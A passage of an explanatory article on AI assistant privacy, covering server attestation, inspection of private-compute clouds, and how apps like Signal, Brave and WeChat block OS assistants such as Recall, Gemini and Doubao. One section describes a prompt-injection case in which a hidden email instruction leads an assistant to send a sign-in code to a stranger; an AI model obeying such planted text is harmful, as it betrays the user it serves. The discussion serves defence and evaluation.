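Millward's report doesn't explain how Copilot will choose between the PC and the cloud, or whether the cloud part will offer anything like PCC's attestation. Without attestation, a request that leaves the PC has only the protections of an ordinary cloud service. The share of requests that stay local could also be a misleading measure of privacy. A request to set a timer contains almost no private information, while "prepare me for tomorrow's meeting" may involve months of email. Requests like the second are the most likely to need a larger model.

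A clear rule would help, such as never sending health records to the cloud without asking the user. If a model decides instead, it may misjudge a document or follow a malicious instruction in it. Software outside the model could enforce the rule by blocking the connection, as an execution container does.

### A private server can still obey a hostile email

All these designs protect data from the company that runs the server, but they don't control whether the model uses the data as the user wants. If the email with the hidden instruction to forward a sign-in code went through PCC, every privacy check could pass. The phone would encrypt the email to an approved server, the approved model would read the instruction, and the server would return a request to send the code and then delete everything. The phone would then send the code to the stranger unless something on the phone blocked the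 request.

Attestation can't detect this because the server is running the software it should be. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show how that program will respond to every email. Apple could use it to confirm that a server runs a particular defence against hostile text, but not that the defence works.

Privacy can make attacks harder to investigate. A company that can't read users' requests can't search them after an attack to find other victims, so it has to rely on reports from users, records on their devices or carefully limited statistics. But keeping everyone's requests in case of an attack would give thieves much more to steal.

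These designs also can't protect what an assistant has to tell an outside service, as in Green's example of the business dinner. Apple's guide lists private information retrieval, a technique that lets a server look up a record in a database without revealing which one. This works for looking up a landmark but not for booking a table.

### What inspection would settle the matter

For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple would have to publish the software and enough source code for researchers to rebuild it and compare the result with the public log. Attestation would also have to cover any setting or file that can change how the server handles a request. Several independent organisations should keep copies of the log and compare them, so that Apple couldn't show different versions to different people.

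Researchers should then test live servers with the powers of a hostile Google employee, including control of the surrounding software and physical access to some machines. They could send thousands of requests containing unique phrases, then search for those phrases in logs, storage, network traffic and memory after each conversation ended. If a well-funded team spent several months on this and recovered nothing, users would have good reason to believe that Google's staff couldn't routinely read their requests. If the team found even a few phrases, the cause would matter more than how many it found, since a single faulty setting could affect every server.

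The same inspection should include the phone or PC. Researchers could compare the device's record of cloud requests with its network traffic, across many kinds of task, to check whether it sent anything to a server without these protections. A setting that kept all processing on the device would make this test much simpler, because any request that left the device would show that the setting had failed.

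Google could allow the same tests of Private AI Compute, and Microsoft could allow them for Copilot's cloud features if it adopts attestation. Even a thorough inspection couldn't rule out a secret flaw in a chip or a stolen manufacturer's key, and inspectors would have to repeat it as the hardware and software changed.

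## Whether an application can keep the assistant out

The maker of a private messenger or a banking application may not want the operating system's assistant to have its users' data at all. Developers have several technical ways to block the assistant, but platform owners designed most of them for other purposes, such as copy protection or defence against malware, and none covers every route an assistant can take to the data.

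### Declaring no actions

The easiest way for an application to refuse the assistant is to declare no actions. Siri then cannot act inside the application, and on Android no assistant can call its functions.

This doesn't keep Gemini off the application's screen, because Computer Control needs nothing from the developer. Google describes no opt-out setting in its guide, and Google decides which applications go on Gemini's list.

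Android can exclude a program from Computer Control. utzcoz found that Computer Control always blocks the screens where Android grants permissions, which should stop an assistant from approving its own requests. Other developers' applications get no such exemption. Employers can set a policy for AppFunctions, but utzcoz found no equivalent for Computer Control in the March 2026 source code.

A developer may have more success keeping Gemini off an application's screens by cooperating with it. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, screen automation doesn't work on applications that are available as Connected Apps, which Gemini reaches through a separate integration. A shopping application could therefore offer Gemini a connection that returns only the data its developer chooses, and Gemini would stay off its screens. This doesn't help a messaging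 application whose developer wants to give Gemini no data at all.

### Hiding a window from screenshots

On Windows, a system program combines the open windows into the picture on the monitor. An application can set a flag that makes its window appear on the monitor but not in any copy of the picture that Windows gives to other programs. The older version of the flag puts a black rectangle where the window would be in a screenshot, while the newer one shows whatever is behind the window, according to the security company IOActive.

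Microsoft confirms that a window with this flag won't appear in Recall or any other screenshot application. It is less clear whether Copilot Vision, which answers questions about a window the user shares, also obeys the flag. Microsoft says that Copilot Vision works with any Windows application but can't analyse material under digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection on films and music. Microsoft's page about Recall calls the flag a DRM flag, but the flag's own reference page says it is neither DRM nor a security feature, and warns that it gives no guarantee.

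The warning is justified because each new dialog or menu may be a separate window that needs its own flag, and the flag can fail in remote desktop sessions. The flag also affects only pictures, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading a window's text through the accessibility interface, as ChatGPT's Computer History does on the Mac.

macOS has a similar flag, which IOActive's *Signal Windows Desktop* (2026) identifies as the Mac counterpart of the Windows one. It is unclear whether Siri's onscreen awareness respects it.

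Android's version is a window flag called FLAG_SECURE. Google's *Secure sensitive activities* explains that the flag prevents screenshots and keeps a window off displays that Android doesn't consider secure, such as a television. According to an older Google guide, it also hides the window from an assistant the user opens over the application. Lee's *SurfaceView reports setSecure in AssistStructure* describes a change to Android that lets assistants identify which parts of a screenshot will be blank. A developer has to set the flag on every window, including dialogs, because Android has no setting that excludes a whole application from assistants.

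Computer Control may treat protected windows differently. It runs applications on a virtual display that Android classes as trusted, and Google's guide doesn't mention these windows. If they appear blank, Gemini would have to stop or tap without seeing the buttons.

### How Signal kept Recall out

Signal began using the Windows flag on 21 May 2025, a year and a day after Microsoft announced Recall. Microsoft had redesigned Recall by then but still gave messaging apps no dedicated setting to exclude themselves. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, a post on Signal's blog, jlund (2025) wrote that Microsoft had "simply given us no other option".

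The new setting, Screen security, is on by default on Windows 11, and Signal's support page *Screen Security* still describes it that way. A screenshot of Signal shows nothing where the chat should be, as with a protected film. This blocks Recall, but it also stops users from saving a picture of an address a friend has sent. Screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with the setting on, so some blind and partially sighted people have to give up the protection to use the application. Users can turn the setting off after confirming a warning.

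Signal's setting applies only to the computer where it is set. If Alice messages Bob and he leaves the setting on, her messages stay out of his Recall. He can turn it off without her knowing, and her own setting doesn't affect his computer.

In August 2026, IOActive showed that code running inside Signal's own process could remove the flag that blocks screenshots, without any visible sign. A separate program couldn't do so, even with administrator rights. This is a serious weakness for anyone relying on the flag to stop malware, but Signal never intended it for that. The flag works against Recall because Recall takes screenshots through Windows in the ordinary way and Microsoft respects the flag, so Signal depends on Microsoft's cooperation to keep Recall out.

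jlund asked platform owners to give developers proper tools for refusing AI systems, and warned that Signal would stop supporting a platform that was no longer suitable for private applications.

### Brave's and AdGuard's blocks

Microsoft already had a more precise tool, which lets a web browser mark a window as private so that Recall doesn't save it. Microsoft supports this only for applications that have registered to open web addresses.

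Starting with version 1.81, the Brave browser marked all its windows as private. HackMag's *Brave Browser Will Block Windows Recall Functionality* reports that Brave's developers did this by setting the value Microsoft had provided for private browsing. Sahib, in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, points out that this method, unlike Signal's, still lets people take ordinary screenshots and use screen readers. Sahib wants Microsoft to offer the same control to every privacy-focused application. The post also gives a good reason to block Recall by default, since an abusive partner could use a stored browsing history against someone.

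Version 7.21 of the ad blocker AdGuard for Windows has a setting that turns Recall off for the whole PC, and it comes on automatically when the user enables Tracking Protection. This would be too broad for someone who wants to search old spreadsheets with Recall but keep private chats out of it. Because the setting doesn't let developers decide for their own applications, it is best seen as a way for users to refuse Recall through a program they trust.

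Microsoft also offers employers a way to exclude one window from Recall without blocking ordinary screenshots. Data loss prevention software, which companies use to keep confidential files from leaking, can remove a single window from a Recall snapshot, and applications can supply labels showing how sensitive their content is. Only Microsoft's Purview currently works with Recall in this way. A messenger's developer can't use this feature to protect someone's home PC, but it shows that the control Signal wanted is technically possible.

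### Android's marking for sensitive elements

With Android 16, Google introduced a way to mark sensitive parts of a screen, such as a password or a payment button. A program with the accessibility permission cannot read or press a marked element unless it has declared itself an accessibility tool. Google's store rejects programs that make this declaration falsely, and Android's malware scanner blocks them on users' phones.

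Google designed the marking to protect against malware that empties bank accounts. An engineer at Revolut, a banking company, welcomed it because the company had previously had to write its own defence. The marking also deals well with the problem Signal ran into on Windows, because a blind customer's screen reader can still read the payment page.

However, Computer Control uses screenshots and a virtual touchscreen instead of an accessibility service, so the marking apparently doesn't restrict Gemini. A rival assistant that relied on the accessibility permission couldn't press the button, while Gemini still might. The marking can therefore protect customers and also give Google's own assistant an advantage, which is awkward for Google in Europe, where it has to offer rivals equal access.

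### Recognising simulated taps on a server

If an application connects to its maker's servers, the servers can also check for signs of automation, such as unusually regular timing or many orders in a few minutes, and refuse to sign the user in or complete a payment. They can do this whatever the operating system allows.

This can block an assistant's actions, but it does little to stop the assistant from reading. Recall can save a picture of a message without sending anything to the messenger's servers.

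A detector can also block people by mistake. As with filters for hostile email, even a fairly accurate detector can stop more people than assistants if assistants make only a small share of the visits. Someone who controls a phone with a switch because of a disability might be especially likely to be mistaken for an assistant.

### The Doubao phone

The makers of China's largest applications suddenly had reason to care about this on 1 December 2025, when ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released its Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reported that the phone cost 3,499 yuan, about $495, and that only developers and people in the industry could buy it. According to China Daily (2025), users could tell the assistant to order a takeaway, book tickets, compare prices across shops or reply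 to messages in WeChat.

Doubao worked because the phone gave it INJECT_EVENTS, a permission to send taps and other input to other applications. Phone manufacturers normally reserve this permission for their own system components. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* quotes an expert who said the assistant was configured "as if it were part of the operating system". The Doubao team acknowledged that it was a system-level permission but denied any malicious hacking.

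The operating system therefore gave Doubao access, but some applications restricted its use. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) describes warnings and logouts in WeChat, and prompts from the shopping application Taobao and the payment service Alipay. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) says that by 6 December several Alibaba applications, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, were reportedly blocking sign-ins from the phone. Some banking applications also blocked it. Digital Watch's *Growing app restrictions hit ByteDance’s AI smartphone rollout* mentions locked accounts and interrupted payments.

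WeChat said it had taken no specific action and suggested that users had triggered its existing security controls. This is plausible, since a system built to catch fraudulent bots would probably react to any software that taps the screen. If so, an automated filter locked people out before anyone at WeChat had considered whether they should be able to use an assistant.

Within a week, ByteDance agreed to limit what the assistant could do. In a statement on 6 December, it said the phone would stop claiming rewards and promotional offers meant for human users (Tech Edition (2025)). It also disabled the assistant in financial services and certain competitive games, and said it was working with application makers on clearer guidelines. It had no plans to make its own phones but was negotiating with several manufacturers to put Doubao on theirs.

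The refusal succeeded because WeChat and Alibaba control services that Chinese phone owners need every day. A small developer who blocked the phone would mostly have lost a few customers. Caixin Global (2025) put the number of smartphone assistant users in China at 535 million, up 65 million in a year. Large services therefore also had a good commercial reason to settle early how assistants could use them.

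| Means of refusal | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Does the platform owner's assistant obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring no actions | Calls to the application's functions | Its screen | Siri does when acting; Gemini can still operate the screens of listed applications |
| Windows capture flag | Pictures of the window | Text from the accessibility interface | Recall does; unclear for Copilot Vision |
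| Windows private marking | Recall snapshots of browsers | Other ways of reading the window | Recall does |
| macOS capture flag | Pictures of the window | Text from the accessibility interface | Unclear for Siri |
| Android's FLAG_SECURE | Screenshots and casting | Functions the application has declared | Assistants opened over the application do; unclear for Computer Control |
| Android's sensitive marking | Accessibility services that aren't declared tools | Screenshots | Apparently doesn't apply to Computer Control |
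| Detection on servers | Sign-ins, orders and payments that look automated | Reading and recording | Can stop any assistant it recognises |

### Who should be able to refuse

Developers have commitments to their users and may have to pay when something goes wrong. If Gemini misreads a screen and orders ten kettles instead of one, the shop has to handle the return. According to Google's help page, users are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases, although Gemini is supposed to hand over control before a transaction is final. A bank that might have to refund a disputed payment has reason to want more than Google's assurance that the handover will work.

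Users can reply that the phone and the account are theirs. Someone may ask a friend to read out a bank statement or book a taxi, and it isn't obvious why the taxi company should be able to forbid the same help from software. The argument is weaker for a group chat, because most of the messages come from other people. Signal's setting is a sensible compromise because the developer chooses a protective default and the user can change it. This gives users more power than jlund's demand for tools to reject AI systems might suggest.

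Platform owners want one rule for every application. If each application set its own conditions, users wouldn't know why an assistant could order from one restaurant but not another. Google leaves the decision to the user. Gemini's screen automation has one permission for the whole feature, and Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises that users will be able to turn automation on for specific applications. This approach is simple and consistent, but Google benefits whenever Gemini can open another application, so it isn't neutral on whether developers should have a say.

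Blocking Recall clearly protects Signal's users. A message that Alice set to disappear should not survive in a searchable record on Bob's PC. Signal gains no sales by blocking Recall, and doing so makes its application less convenient.

A shop that blocks a price-comparing assistant is protecting its own revenue. If it charges £38 for a kettle that a rival sells for £30, blocking the assistant helps it keep customers who would otherwise find the cheaper one. Shopping applications also earn money when people look at advertisements and recommendations, which an assistant can skip. The shop may cite security, which may be a valid reason to restrict payments but doesn't justify hiding a price it shows to anyone who opens the application.

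Many applications that refuse assistants do so to protect both their income and their users. An application that gives people coupons for visiting every day loses money if Doubao collects them automatically, and honest customers may get fewer coupons as a result. Keeping assistants out of competitive games protects the other players as well as the game's income.

An application that lets its own assistant, or a paying partner's, do what it forbids to others needs to explain why the others are more dangerous. It also matters how much the application blocks. Blocking every sign-in from a phone is far more than a shop needs to prevent automated payments, though Alibaba may not have had a reliable way to tell Doubao's taps from its customers'.

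### What a workable rule would need

Developers would first need a documented setting that covers a whole application, so that a dialog they forgot to protect doesn't leak what the main window hides. The setting should let them control separately whether an assistant can record, read or act. The messaging app Signal could then refuse all three, while a banking app could let an assistant read a balance but not move money.

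The operating system would have to enforce the signal against every assistant, including its own. When an application refuses to be read, the refusal would have to cover screenshots, the accessibility interface and the search index, because an assistant blocked from one could use another. Taps from an assistant should also carry a label that the application can check. In China, such a label would have let a service refuse an assistant's payment without locking the customer out of the account. A shop could also use the label to block price comparisons, so competition authorities would need to be able to examine refusals by large services.

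Accessibility tools have to keep working, and Google's exemption for declared tools is a good start. But these tools are getting harder to distinguish from assistants. A blind person might use Gemini or Copilot Vision to describe a picture that a screen reader can't interpret. Blocking these assistants for everyone would take away help that some people need, but an application couldn't keep them out at all if they were exempt for every user.

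An override for each application, with a warning like Signal's, seems the best answer. It would leave Alice exposed if Bob turned it on. Signal could tell her that he had used it, but that might reveal his disability.

Anyone should be able to test whether the rule works. A tester could write a small application that shows one random phrase in a protected window and another in an ordinary window, then ask each assistant to summarise the screen, search past activity and press a button in both windows. The protected phrase should not appear in any answer, stored record or request to a server, and the button beside it should not respond to the assistant. If the ordinary phrase doesn't appear either, the test has failed, because the assistant may not have read the screen at all. A screen reader would still have to read both phrases aloud. The tester would need to repeat the test with dialogs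 and notifications, and after every major update to the operating system.
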